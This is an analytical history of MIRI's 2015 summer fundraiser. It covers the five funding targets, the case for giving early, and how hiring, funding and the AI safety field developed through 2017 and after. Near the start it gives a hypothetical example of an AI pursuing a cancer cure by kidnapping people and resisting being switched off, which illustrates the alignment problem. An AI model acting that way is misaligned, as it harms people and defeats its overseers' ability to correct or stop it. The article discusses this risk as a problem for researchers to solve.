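# MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser: Nate Soares's Growth Plans and What Followed

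## MIRI in mid-2015 and a fundraiser with five targets

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2015 it worked on the mathematics of making very capable AI systems safe, but its main focus has since become policy and communications (MIRI 2024). According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. After the 2012 Singularity Summit, it sold that yearly conference and changed its name. In July and August 2015 it ran its largest fundraiser up to that time. It set five funding targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and told donors what it would do with the money at each one. Some of those plans are specific enough to check.

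AI alignment, MIRI's subject, is the problem of building highly capable AI systems that do what their makers and users intend. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, gave the example of a system built to bring about a cancer cure soon. If it plans well enough, it may work out that the surest route runs through kidnapping people for experiments and resisting any attempt to switch it off. There is no malice in this, only a goal that somebody wrote down badly. (Nate Soares was MIRI's new executive director. He recalled that the term "alignment" came from Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook; MIRI had previously talked about "Friendly AI".)

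MIRI published its research programme, later known as the agent foundations agenda, around the turn of 2015. Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) sorts the programme's open problems under three headings. "High reliability" covers the theory of how an ideal reasoner should reason and decide, including logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved. "Error tolerance" is about systems that let their operators correct them, and "value specification" is about getting human values into a machine. To explain why the research was so theoretical, Soares liked to say that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued the goal of making as much diamond as possible.

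### Why 2015 looked like an opening

MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports that fewer than five people worked on alignment full-time in mid-2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines much smarter than people. In the same piece, Soares dated the turning point to January 2015, when the newly formed Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI professors, industry researchers and the few organisations studying long-term AI risk to a conference in Puerto Rico. Soares expected to argue about whether the risk was serious but found people agreeing that there was work to do. An open letter followed, with a list of research priorities that drew heavily on MIRI's papers, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme.

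Soares was not a neutral witness to the mood in the room, but MIRI did win $299,310 of the money. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, posted on 1 July 2015, lists $250,000 over three years for MIRI's own research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on forecasting the effects of advanced AI. Bensinger (2015) told supporters in *July 2015 Newsletter* that the larger grant would pay for three workshops and several researcher-years. That grant averages about $83,000 a year, while MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015), so it would have to rely on donors to fund a much bigger research team.

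MIRI had started preparing for one straight after Puerto Rico. It scheduled six summer workshops to introduce mathematicians and computer scientists to its open problems, and set up a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Both were partly meant to find people to hire.

### A new director and his measures of success

Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since 2011, left for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Soares took over on 1 June 2015. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, and joined the staff the following spring. He had written a dozen papers in about a year, half of them as primary author. His promotion meant MIRI lost one of its four full-time researchers just as growing the research team became one of his top priorities.

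Ten days into the job he took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their giving to do as much good as possible. Somebody asked how MIRI measured its own success. Soares (2015), in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, joked that the first metric was the number of friendly AIs produced, and then gave a list of things that one can mostly count:

- posts on MIRI's research forum, papers written, papers published, and papers published in high-prestige venues
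- conferences attended and papers written with collaborators
- research associates, workshop attendees, and people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result
- the size of the research team

The list also included progress on the core technical problems. Soares called this very fuzzy and said that was why the concrete numbers mattered. He set no levels for any of them, but he loosely forecast that paper output in 2015 would resemble 2014's, and he hoped for more and better publications starting in 2016.

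In another answer, five weeks before the fundraiser began, Soares said that MIRI was "talent-constrained" for the moment, rather than held back by money. He thought it quite plausible that MIRI would hire a handful of researchers before the end of the year. Its runway (how long its reserves would last at planned spending) would then start to look short, and money would be the constraint again. The fundraiser was meant to bring in money before the shortage that MIRI expected its hiring to cause.

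### The end of matching

MIRI's previous summer drives had relied on matching. MIRI (2014) announced that several major donors would match every gift dollar for dollar, up to $200,000, and invited readers to "double your impact". GiveWell had been criticising such claims for years. Its 2011 post *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* argues that most matches are probably illusory, because the large donor was going to give the money anyway and has merely agreed to call it a match. GiveWell allowed that some matches are real, since a funder may want to fund a project only if its whole budget is raised, or may use a conditional pledge to draw other people's money to a favourite charity. But GiveWell could find no large donor to its own top charities whose gift would have depended on other people's.

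The effective altruism writer Ben Kuhn asked instead whether matching raises more money. He found seven field experiments and put the effect at around 20%, with high uncertainty. He had serious concerns about the methods of five, and the other two found that matching works in different ways. In a mailing to 50,000 past donors of a liberal political nonprofit, the offer of a match raised the share of people who gave by 22% and left the size of gifts about the same. In a mailing to 15,000 prospective donors of a Lutheran charity, the share who gave did not change, but the gifts grew by 42%. Kuhn's findings support dropping the match less than MIRI's mention of him as a sceptic might suggest, since by his estimate a match probably helps a bit. But most of the evidence comes from impersonal mailings, so it may not apply to MIRI's donors, who knew the organisation well.

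MIRI's own reasons had more to do with those donors. Most of the large ones were happy to give whether or not anybody matched them, and a match drew attention to the interplay between large and small donors, while MIRI preferred to talk about its projects. Soares explained that in 2015 the people who would normally have put up matching funds gave directly to the drive. That makes the totals roughly comparable across years, since half of the approximately $400,000 raised in the 2014 summer drive was the match.

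During the drive, one supporter still offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, telling sceptics that the money would probably not have come to MIRI soon otherwise. Other donors claimed all five matches. By December 2017, MIRI was taking part in a matching challenge again (MIRI 2017), and GiveWell itself later announced more matching campaigns.

### The five targets

MIRI (2015) set five funding targets instead of a single goal with a donation match, and invited donors to decide together how fast it should grow.

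| Target | MIRI's name for it | Research team | What else the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | Six to eight people | All current work, with a twelve-month runway |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | About ten people | One or two type theorists; a visiting scholar programme |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | As many as MIRI could sustainably add | A full-time recruiter of mathematicians; more competitive pay |
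| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | No figure | Stronger operations; specialised conferences and programming tournaments; a longer runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | At least one further team, with a different approach | Work on alignment outside the existing agenda |

The levels were cumulative, and donations were not conditional on reaching the next one. The boundaries between levels were also looser than they appear in a table. At $750,000, for instance, MIRI would have carried out some of its $1.5 million plans. The promise of ten researchers is the easiest to test, but the launch post on MIRI's site gave no deadline for it, while on the Effective Altruism Forum Soares wrote that the team would grow to ten "over the course of the year". MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) adds that ten was about the limit in the near term without a major increase in recruitment.

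The $1.5 million level was meant to fund that increase. Until then, MIRI had recruited passively, by publishing ideas online and getting to know the best of the people who turned up. MIRI's *Target 3* (2015), posted on 7 August, describes hiring a technically skilled "research steward" to seek out rising mathematicians and AI researchers, including people who had never heard of MIRI. These recruits would want better terms, so MIRI would start paying market rates. It had already lost potential researchers who hoped to support a family on one income or felt pressure to earn as much as their peers. It would also spend money on larger offices, better benefits and a longer runway, because candidates would be comparing it with academia. MIRI would tell good candidates who did not fit its vacancies about the Oxford and Cambridge institutes working on existential risk.

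The $6 million plan was much vaguer. Wei Dai, a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, asked what the different approach would be. Soares, posting as So8res, replied that MIRI had several candidates and had not settled on one (*MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!*, So8res 2015). The candidates included the researcher Paul Christiano's idea of reducing alignment to reliable predictions about human behaviour, and a set of projects chosen to appeal to mainstream AI or security professionals. Dai himself suggested a team to study what happens when an AI built from neural networks becomes very powerful without quite sharing human values.

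### The type theory project

Type theory is a field of both mathematics and computer science. In everyday programming, a type is a label such as "whole number" or "text" that lets the computer detect errors such as multiplying a name by seven. In some languages, a type can express a theorem. A program of that type is a proof of the theorem, so a computer can check the proof by checking the program.

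MIRI wanted to use a language of this kind to write programs that could take apart and check other programs in the same language. As far as MIRI knew, nobody had yet done this in full, even for Agda, a well-known language of this type. The project appealed to MIRI because much of the agent foundations agenda concerns reasoners that have to judge other reasoners like themselves. MIRI's researchers had been studying this problem with equations on whiteboards, and the project would give them code to run. It also had nearer-term uses. For example, a software verifier in an operating system could confirm that a more powerful verifier can safely replace it.

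If the fundraiser reached $500,000, MIRI would hire one or two specialists to build such tools full-time. It also hoped to get to know type theorists, whose field is important for writing highly reliable programs. This plan in particular persuaded at least one donor, who gave $540 to help reach "the type-theory goal".

The visiting scholar programme at the same level was simpler. Interested professors would spend a summer with MIRI, which would pay their summer salaries, and a few graduate students or postdocs would come too.

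### Where the team stood before the drive

At the start of the drive, the core research team, meaning MIRI's full-time research fellows, had three members. MIRI (2015) named them on the last day of the drive as co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had joined in March. Jessica Taylor was due to start on 1 August and another research fellow on 1 September, and MIRI already had the money for both from earlier gifts and grants, so the fundraiser should not be credited with them. Without the drive, MIRI would have had five researchers and about a year of runway. Measured from there, target 1 would pay for one to three extra people, and target 2 for about five.

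Five is probably the better baseline, because *Targets 1 and 2* is more exact about names and dates than Soares's earlier post, but it may be slightly low. In that post, published two days before, he wrote that MIRI could afford "an additional researcher (or possibly two)" and still keep twelve months in reserve. He also mentioned two new researchers who had already signed. If he meant one or two on top of those, existing funds would have covered six or seven researchers.

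In MIRI's annual review, Malo Bourgon wrote that the team doubled from three to six during 2015. The original three were Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. This figure can also mislead, because the count starts in January and so includes LaVictoire, who arrived four months before the fundraiser opened.

### How the drive went

The drive opened in mid-July and ran for six weeks. It passed the first target with four weeks to go and reached $400,000 on 7 August. Donations then slowed, and the total crossed $500,000 with about a week left. On the morning of 31 August, the last day, it was $543,373. The final total was $631,957 from 263 donors. Some of the last $88,584 may have been recorded late, since MIRI also counted contributions from donors' employers.

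The average gift was about $2,400, but few donors gave close to that amount. The gifts people announced on LessWrong ranged from $10 to $25,000. MIRI's summer drives over the previous five years had raised an average of $340,000, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), so the 2015 total was a large increase. It took MIRI past its second target and about 13% of the way from the second to the third.

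Other MIRI pages give slightly different totals. A newsletter sent soon after the drive (MIRI, 2015) lists $629,123 from 258 donors, and the annual review lists $632,011. MIRI did not explain the differences, but it had warned in its 2014 review that its published figures change slightly as staff correct errors in the donor database. Gifts that arrived or cleared late would also change the totals. The highest and lowest totals differ by less than $3,000.

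## The case for giving in 2015 and how its forecasts turned out

Early in the drive, Soares argued that donors should not wait. In MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, posted on 20 July 2015, he wrote that he would "very likely take $10M today over $20M in five years". He called this a bold statement, and $10 million was well above the drive's highest funding target.

### Two reasons to give early

Soares saw a decent chance that some very large funders would enter the field within five years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research, seemed as if it might start funding AI safety work. Stuart Russell already had some money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to study how to align machines with human values. If such funding grew, a gift in 2020 would add little to what the field already had. Soares admitted that the public money might never come,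 or might go to the wrong places, as he believed had happened with nanotechnology. But if he had to bet, he expected money to become much easier to find.

His other reason was that early growth would give MIRI more influence. In the main fundraiser post, Soares pointed to the first workshops on safety and ethics at the leading AI conferences. Researchers were becoming interested but did not yet agree on how to approach the problem, so a group with years of experience could affect what the newcomers did. He feared that otherwise all the attention might go to short-term projects such as safer drones and driverless cars. He expected MIRI to grow substantially at some point, but thought that waiting until 2018 would plausibly mean missing some big opportunities.

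These reasons support slightly different conclusions. Scarce funding is a reason to give early to any good alignment group, while the argument from influence applies only to a group whose methods deserve to spread. In the nanotechnology case, where big funders arrive and back the wrong work, MIRI would find money just as scarce in 2020, so the argument from scarcity would fail, but early influence on the field would matter even more.

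### What the exchange rate implies

Soares preferred $10 million immediately to $20 million in five years, which implies a discount rate of at least 2^(1/5) − 1, or about 15% a year. His rate may have been higher, because he did not say how much money in five years he would value the same as $10 million now. A donor who invested $10 million at 7% a year would have about $14 million in 2020, so on Soares's valuation giving immediately was much better.

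It is unclear whether MIRI could have spent an extra $10 million in time. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its budget was $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016, and it planned to spend about $2.25 million in 2017. So $10 million was about six years of spending at the 2015 rate, and nearly twice the total for those three years. If the opening lasted three years, MIRI would have had to spend an extra $3.3 million a year, roughly tripling its budget at once.

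Any money left when the opening closed would be worth no more than other late money. Suppose a dollar spent late is worth 1, a dollar spent during the opening is worth *v*, and MIRI can spend a share *f* of the gift in time. The $10 million is then worth more than $20 million later only if *v* is greater than 1 + 1/*f*. Early dollars have to be worth more than twice as much as late ones if MIRI spends the whole gift in time, more than three times as much if it spends half, and more than six times as much if it spends a fifth. This calculation somewhat undervalues reserves, since MIRI also wanted a longer runway to help with recruitment.

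This was much less of a problem for the people reading the post. The whole drive raised less than five months' spending at the 2015 rate, so MIRI could have used the money while the opportunity lasted, provided it found people to hire.

That proviso is one of the argument's main premises. Soares wrote that MIRI would soon be unable to hire more researchers without more funding, the shortage he had predicted in June. But by December 2018 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018) thought that a lack of skills was holding back its priority areas, including technical AI safety, more than a lack of funding. This evidence concerns the field three years later, not MIRI in 2015, but it suggests that more funding did not easily produce more researchers.

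The other big premise is that MIRI's agenda was worth spreading. Soares hardly argued for this in *Why Now Matters* and left that argument to other posts in the series. A donor who doubted the premise had little reason to care whether MIRI gained influence early.

### What readers replied

On LessWrong, where MIRI reposted the piece, one reader saw it as a case for first-mover advantage and thought MIRI should say so more plainly. This reader had talked to people who wanted MIRI to help shape the field but felt it was asking for more money than it needed. Those people had not connected the fundraiser with the advantage of moving first.

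Another, less friendly reader wrote that MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, but not enough to grow even faster, "and you call that a need". Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that Soares had not used the word "need", but that the summary was otherwise right. MIRI could already afford its team of five, so the case for the fundraiser rested entirely on the value of growing faster.

The most interesting reply came from a small donor who had given $50 the year before and $100 the previous week. The donor was considering a larger gift but did not feel able to judge MIRI's work. They were inclined to give more once mainstream AI researchers were more involved with the work, but felt "conflicted" because they thought donations would do less good by then.

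A rough calculation illustrates this conflict. Suppose the donor thinks MIRI's agenda is good with probability *p* and otherwise worthless, and that waiting five years would reveal which. If it proved worthless, the money could then go to something as useful as a good agenda would have been. At Soares's exchange rate, a dollar given at once is worth 2*p*, compared with 1 for a dollar held back, so the donor should give early if *p* is above one half. If two years were enough to find out, waiting would lose less value, and *p* would have to be above about 76%. Real evidence is never so conclusive, which makes waiting less attractive than this calculation suggests.

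Mainstream involvement was also a poor sign for the donor to wait for. In August 2016 MIRI said it focused on the parts of the problem "least concordant with academic and industry incentives". If so, most AI researchers might ignore the work even if it was good. The donor would have learned more from an outside review of the research, such as the one Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, carried out in 2016.

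### How much money arrived

Soares was right about private money, and it came sooner than he needed it to. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of groups explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. In 2014 nearly all the spending was at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes of this kind. For 2019, 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that donors in the effective altruism community gave about $40 million for work on AI risk, based on a three-year average of Open Philanthropy's grants plus a guess for other donors.

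For more recent years, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, totals the main funders' grants. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, lists its best guesses for each funder in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the field, from AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
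| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a loose forecast |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruist funding, from 80,000 Hours |
| 2024 | About $111 million | Grants, from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2025 | About $570 million | Sum of the funders listed by Manifund |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | The same, as expected on 1 November |

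These figures are not directly comparable. The early ones include company researchers, whom the later ones mostly leave out, and the sums for 2025 and 2026 count some money twice when one funder gives through another. The 2024 figure is probably much too low. It includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in commitments for that year. Still, no plausible correction would erase growth this large.

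Open Philanthropy accounts for much of the early growth. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events and grants, puts its giving to technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The 2015 figure roughly equals its contribution to Elon Musk's grants programme. In 2016 it granted $5.6 million over two years to Russell's new centre at Berkeley. Most of the 2017 total was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, made in March, 20 months after Soares's post.

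Companies were slower to build safety teams. AI Impacts estimated that, at the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them very new, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven fellows. Part of the growth in spending came from paying the same people far more, because several researchers had left MIRI, other nonprofits, and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* later estimated that the safety teams of four companies would cost about $32 million a year to run as nonprofits.

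Soares's hint about public money was much less accurate. NSF did start a dedicated programme, but it didn't post the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), until February 2023, more than seven years after his post. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research* describes a year of negotiation before the call, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million. Private money therefore helped to bring in public money, whereas Soares had imagined the government as a big new funder in its own right. Under a later programme, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), NSF and DARPA plan to fund university research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them withstand attack, for the sake of national security.

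This growth supports the exchange rate if every doubling of the field's budget does about the same amount of good. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the total budget, so the rise from $3.28 million in 2015 to $40 million in 2019 would leave it worth about a twelfth as much. Soares only needed it to lose half its value by 2020, so on this assumption he was, if anything, too cautious.

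But the calculation treats all alignment work as interchangeable. Donors who agreed had good reason to give early, though not to MIRI in particular. The $30 million for OpenAI is irrelevant to donors who thought only MIRI's kind of research would help, and money for that research stayed scarce for longer. So although the forecast came true for the field, it is a much weaker argument for giving to MIRI.

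Coefficient Giving still saw a case for haste after the money arrived. In September 2026, when it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, it wrote that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years", because organisations need time to hire and plan, and a wave of new philanthropic money may be coming. Soares had thought that the field might have all the funding it could use within a few years. Eleven years later, Coefficient Giving still saw more promising projects than people to work on them. Soares may still have been right about the value of giving in 2015, but it was evidently not the last good time to give.

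### Whose methods spread

The influence argument got its first real test within a year. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. These were how to keep systems from causing harmful side effects, keep them from exploiting flaws in the measure used to score them, let them explore safely while learning, supervise them when humans cannot check everything, and keep them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and argued for grounding the subject in real machine learning research.

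Paul Christiano was a co-author. In 2015, Soares had named Christiano's approach as a candidate for the second team in the $6 million plan. MIRI never raised that money, but work of this kind went ahead elsewhere.

Five weeks after the Google paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presented the institute's own machine learning agenda. Its eight research areas would take up about half of MIRI's research time. MIRI had outlined the programme earlier, so it was not simply a reaction to the Google paper. In one example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. The robot could notice that it is unsure whether cats are food and ask somebody, or it could conservatively assume that they are not. MIRI planned to study both approaches.

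MIRI also compared the principles behind the agendas. Its original programme started with the long-term problems that people understood least, because those would probably need the most work. *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems most relevant to existing systems, because AI researchers could most easily connect them to their current work. The second principle is much better for recruiting researchers.

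MIRI's map of the agendas lists at least a rough counterpart in MIRI's own work for each of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* except safe exploration. Some of this overlap may be due to MIRI's influence, or the two groups may have noticed the same difficulties independently. But *Concrete Problems* has no counterpart to three central topics of the agent foundations agenda: decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which is about how a reasoner can trust successors smarter than itself.

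After that, MIRI did much of the adapting. It chose its new agenda partly to encourage machine learning researchers to do more alignment work. *Concrete Problems* also led MIRI to spend less time on outreach to the wider AI community and more on working with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

This was true even though MIRI had the early lead that Soares wanted it to use. Its 2015 budget equaled about half of the field's estimated spending, and in February 2017 AI Impacts still described MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project. For the sake of diversity, AI Impacts suggested developing more research leaders for *Concrete Problems* and other agendas. However, MIRI had far less than $10 million to spend.

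The lead did not last. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces a line from *Concrete Problems* through a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Its count of papers on RLHF and related methods rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Agent foundations faded over the same period, and MIRI changed its mission in 2024. In the dataset, foundations and strategy fall from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but this drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the first period has only nine events. The counts of papers are also rough because they depend on keywords.

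More money in 2015 might not have changed this. According to the genealogy, researchers turned to existing systems because by 2020 powerful AI looked likely to come from large neural networks. This interpretation is reasonable, and no plausible MIRI budget would have altered the course of machine learning. A bigger MIRI might have trained more people or started its machine learning work sooner, but it is impossible to tell from the record how much that would have mattered.

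Soares's narrower hope, that long-term risks would continue to get attention, did come true. Amodei and colleagues wanted the research problems they proposed to be useful for both short-term and long-term risks, and later researchers tested models for dangerous capabilities and deception. MIRI can claim some of the credit. For example, it partly supported a collaboration between DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute on corrigibility, the problem of building systems that let people correct them. But the researchers who brought these concerns into mainstream AI mostly used methods other than those MIRI had asked donors to fund in 2015.

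## Hiring and money from September 2015 to December 2017

According to MIRI's own targets, the money it raised in the summer of 2015 was enough for a team of about ten researchers. It had six at the end of 2015 and seven in March 2017.

### Who came and who left

On 31 August 2015, the last day of the drive, MIRI announced three new researchers and told its supporters, "We owe this new growth to you." This slightly overstated the donors' role, because MIRI could already afford one of the three posts before the drive. The mathematician Andrew Critch took that post and started on 1 September. Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a mathematics PhD, arrived in December. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, planned to come in the autumn but put the job off until 2016. In October 2016, MIRI (2016) still described him as signed on, but he does not appear in its lists of new staff for 2017 and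 2018.

| Date | Change in the research team |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2015 | Jessica Taylor starts |
| 1 September 2015 | Andrew Critch starts |
| December 2015 | Scott Garrabrant starts; Mihály Bárász defers |
| September 2016 | Ryan Carey starts as an assistant research fellow, a junior post with a fixed term |
| April 2017 | Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff start, both from Google |
| By July 2017 | Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have joined; Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire have left |
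| December 2017 | MIRI announces its first engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton |

MIRI (2016) reported a team of six at the end of 2015. It had expected five without the fundraiser, so the fundraiser had probably added one researcher by then. Six was also the bottom of the range for the first target, although donors had met the second.

Only Carey joined in the roughly sixteen months between Garrabrant's arrival and April 2017. MIRI (2017) described hiring Eisenstat and Herreshoff as the start of its first wave of new research fellowships since 2015. Soares had expected the team to reach ten "over the course of the year". A year after the drive, MIRI had six research fellows and one assistant fellow, and two more people had agreed to join, which would have brought the team to nine (MIRI, 2016).

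It is less clear whether MIRI ever reached ten. In March 2017 it still had seven fellows and assistant fellows, and expected to have ten within three or four months (MIRI 2017). Four researchers had joined by July, but MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also reports the departures of Taylor and LaVictoire, which left a net gain of two when MIRI needed three. Carey had also taken on a second affiliation that spring, with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (MIRI 2017).

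By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth recruit was about to bring the total to 20 (MIRI, 2019). That implies about 11 research staff at the end of 2017. But this count includes engineers, among them Liptrap and Tarleton, so it does not establish that MIRI had ten research fellows. Most likely, MIRI reached roughly the promised size more than two years after the fundraiser, and only with engineers included.

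### The other goals

MIRI had two further plans at the $500,000 level, and neither went as described. For the type theory project, it took on an intern, Jack Gallagher, before the drive ended. He began translating some of MIRI's tools into type theory, and MIRI held a workshop on the subject in April 2016. It advertised the full-time job but decided to hire a few more core researchers first. In March 2017 it postponed hiring a type theorist for at least another six months. The donor who gave $540 for this project therefore helped pay for an intern and a workshop.

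Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell with closely related skills, eventually joined in November 2018. A year later, a good deal of MIRI's work was in Haskell, and MIRI was looking for people who knew dependent types, which can express theorems. Kmett's project was to make programming languages efficient and highly reliable. Its aim was similar to that of the 2015 plan, though MIRI did not present it as the same project.

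The visiting scholar programme became a colloquium series, which MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute in the early summer of 2016. The series brought in more than fifty researchers for shorter visits, instead of paying a few professors for a whole summer. It had eighteen talks and three weekend workshops, and the speakers included Stuart Russell. The series reached many more people, but a professor who spent a summer at MIRI would have had a much better chance to take up one of its problems. MIRI did not make the series a yearly event, and in 2017 it cut its events budget and held more internal retreats.

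MIRI had long had research associates, who worked with it from other institutions, mostly unpaid. After the drive it began paying them for substantial amounts of research time. This was one of the drive's more useful results, though it was not among the headline plans. Seven people made significant contributions as associates during 2015, and three of them (Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen) later joined full-time. Paid part-time work let MIRI see what someone could do before offering a permanent job, and it suited people who still had a degree to finish.

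MIRI also kept the idea of a second research team, and listed it again in its winter fundraiser at the same price of $6 million (MIRI, 2015). In 2016 it started a second research programme, the machine learning agenda, but this took up half the existing team's time. The programme lost much of its staff when Taylor, who had led it, and LaVictoire left. In December 2017 MIRI mentioned its 2015 interest in running several research programmes at once and announced that it was now going ahead (MIRI, 2017). By then it was on course for an income of $5.8 million that year, though no single fundraiser had come near the $6 million target.

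MIRI also carried out some of its plans for the $1.5 million level late. It had wanted to pay more competitively, and by the end of 2017 it was generally willing to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. In 2018 it raised the pay of some existing staff, who had been earning well below market rates. Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist and company founder who joined MIRI's board, helped with recruitment in 2017. There is no sign that MIRI hired the "research steward" it had described to donors.

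### Income, spending and reserves

| Year | Raised | Spent | Planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | About $1.65 million | No comparable figure |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | About $1.73 million | $1.825 million |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | Just under $2.1 million | $2.1–2.5 million |

MIRI spent slightly more in 2015 than it raised, even with its largest fundraiser yet. This points to a weakness in the second target, because the $500,000 was a single sum and ten researchers would need salaries every year. In January 2016 MIRI estimated that it would have to raise close to $2 million a year by mid-2017 to support a team of about ten. Its 2015 income, including the summer fundraiser, was about $400,000 less than that.

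MIRI raised $328,148 in its winter 2015 fundraiser. It had wanted $150,000 to hold steady and $450,000 to be confident that it could keep growing at the same rate. It began 2016 with twelve months of reserves.

In 2016 MIRI received $300,000 from Borgeson and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. It also combined its summer and winter drives into one, which ran from 16 September to 31 October and had a basic target of $750,000. MIRI (2016) warned during the drive that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. According to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), the total nearly doubled in the last week but ended at $589,316, about $160,000 short of the target.

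Many donors were probably waiting until the end of the year to decide, as MIRI suspected. It received about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, when it had run winter drives. The $160,000 gap had closed by 22 December, so it seems to have been mostly a matter of timing. MIRI could not know this in November, when it was deciding how many people to try out.

On 30 May 2017 an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave MIRI $1.01 million, which MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) describes as a surprise. In October Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the December fundraiser raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target. The largest gift, worth about $764,000, came from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik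 Buterin.

Luck had a lot to do with this, because about two-thirds of the December money was in cryptocurrency, which was near a market peak. Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the money raised across the whole year, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Without the cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI still raised about $3.4 million in 2017, about 50% more than its entire income in 2016. From then on, it had far more money than it needed to pay for its existing team.

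### What held growth back

MIRI told its donors that a lack of money was limiting its hiring. In December 2015 it was considering several research fellows and expected to hire them significantly faster if funding were less tight. In November 2016 it had a number of candidates it wanted to try out for three months each, but it could not afford to try them all. It thought that each extra $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more trial over the next eighteen months, up to a limit of three to five trials. After donors closed the funding gap that December, MIRI still called itself "funding-constrained" in this respect.

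MIRI did have money in reserve, however. It had entered the 2016 drive with about fourteen months of runway at a planned $2–2.2 million a year, or roughly $2.3–2.6 million, which was easily enough for a few three-month trials. It worried about later years, because a research fellowship is a permanent job and every new fellow uses up the reserve faster. If donors made up the shortfall, MIRI planned to use new gifts to hire researchers fairly quickly; otherwise, it would build a bigger reserve before growing much. This was a sensible way to run a small nonprofit that depended on individual donors, but it means that the limit came partly from MIRI's caution about its future income.

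These statements also come from appeals for money, in which MIRI had a reason to stress its need for funds. Its underspending is better evidence because reporting it doesn't help a fundraiser. MIRI spent about $95,000 less than planned in 2016. It had already said that it expected to underspend because it had hired fewer new researchers than expected. Its 2016 budget included $150,000 for new research staff, so the underspend was nearly two-thirds of that amount.

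In the same year, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity awarded MIRI $75,000 for a project on corrigibility with Stuart Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. The project was cancelled because nobody filled the postdoctoral post in time.

Some of the delay was deliberate. MIRI slowed hiring in the first half of 2016 so that the people who had joined in 2015 could settle in, and its researchers spent much of that period writing up results and proposals. Recruits also took a long time to arrive, and even one late arrival visibly affects the growth of a team of six or seven. Demski had accepted a fellowship by August 2016 but had to finish a PhD first, and Bárász had postponed without a firm date.

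MIRI's growth mostly didn't pick up in 2017 despite large gifts, which suggests that money wasn't the main obstacle. The evidence is imperfect, because most of the money arrived in the last three months of the year. MIRI spent less than its central estimate of $2.25 million, and the largest deviation came when the researchers working on the machine learning agenda left on good terms. In December it said higher turnover was why it had added fewer staff, on net, than it had budgeted for.

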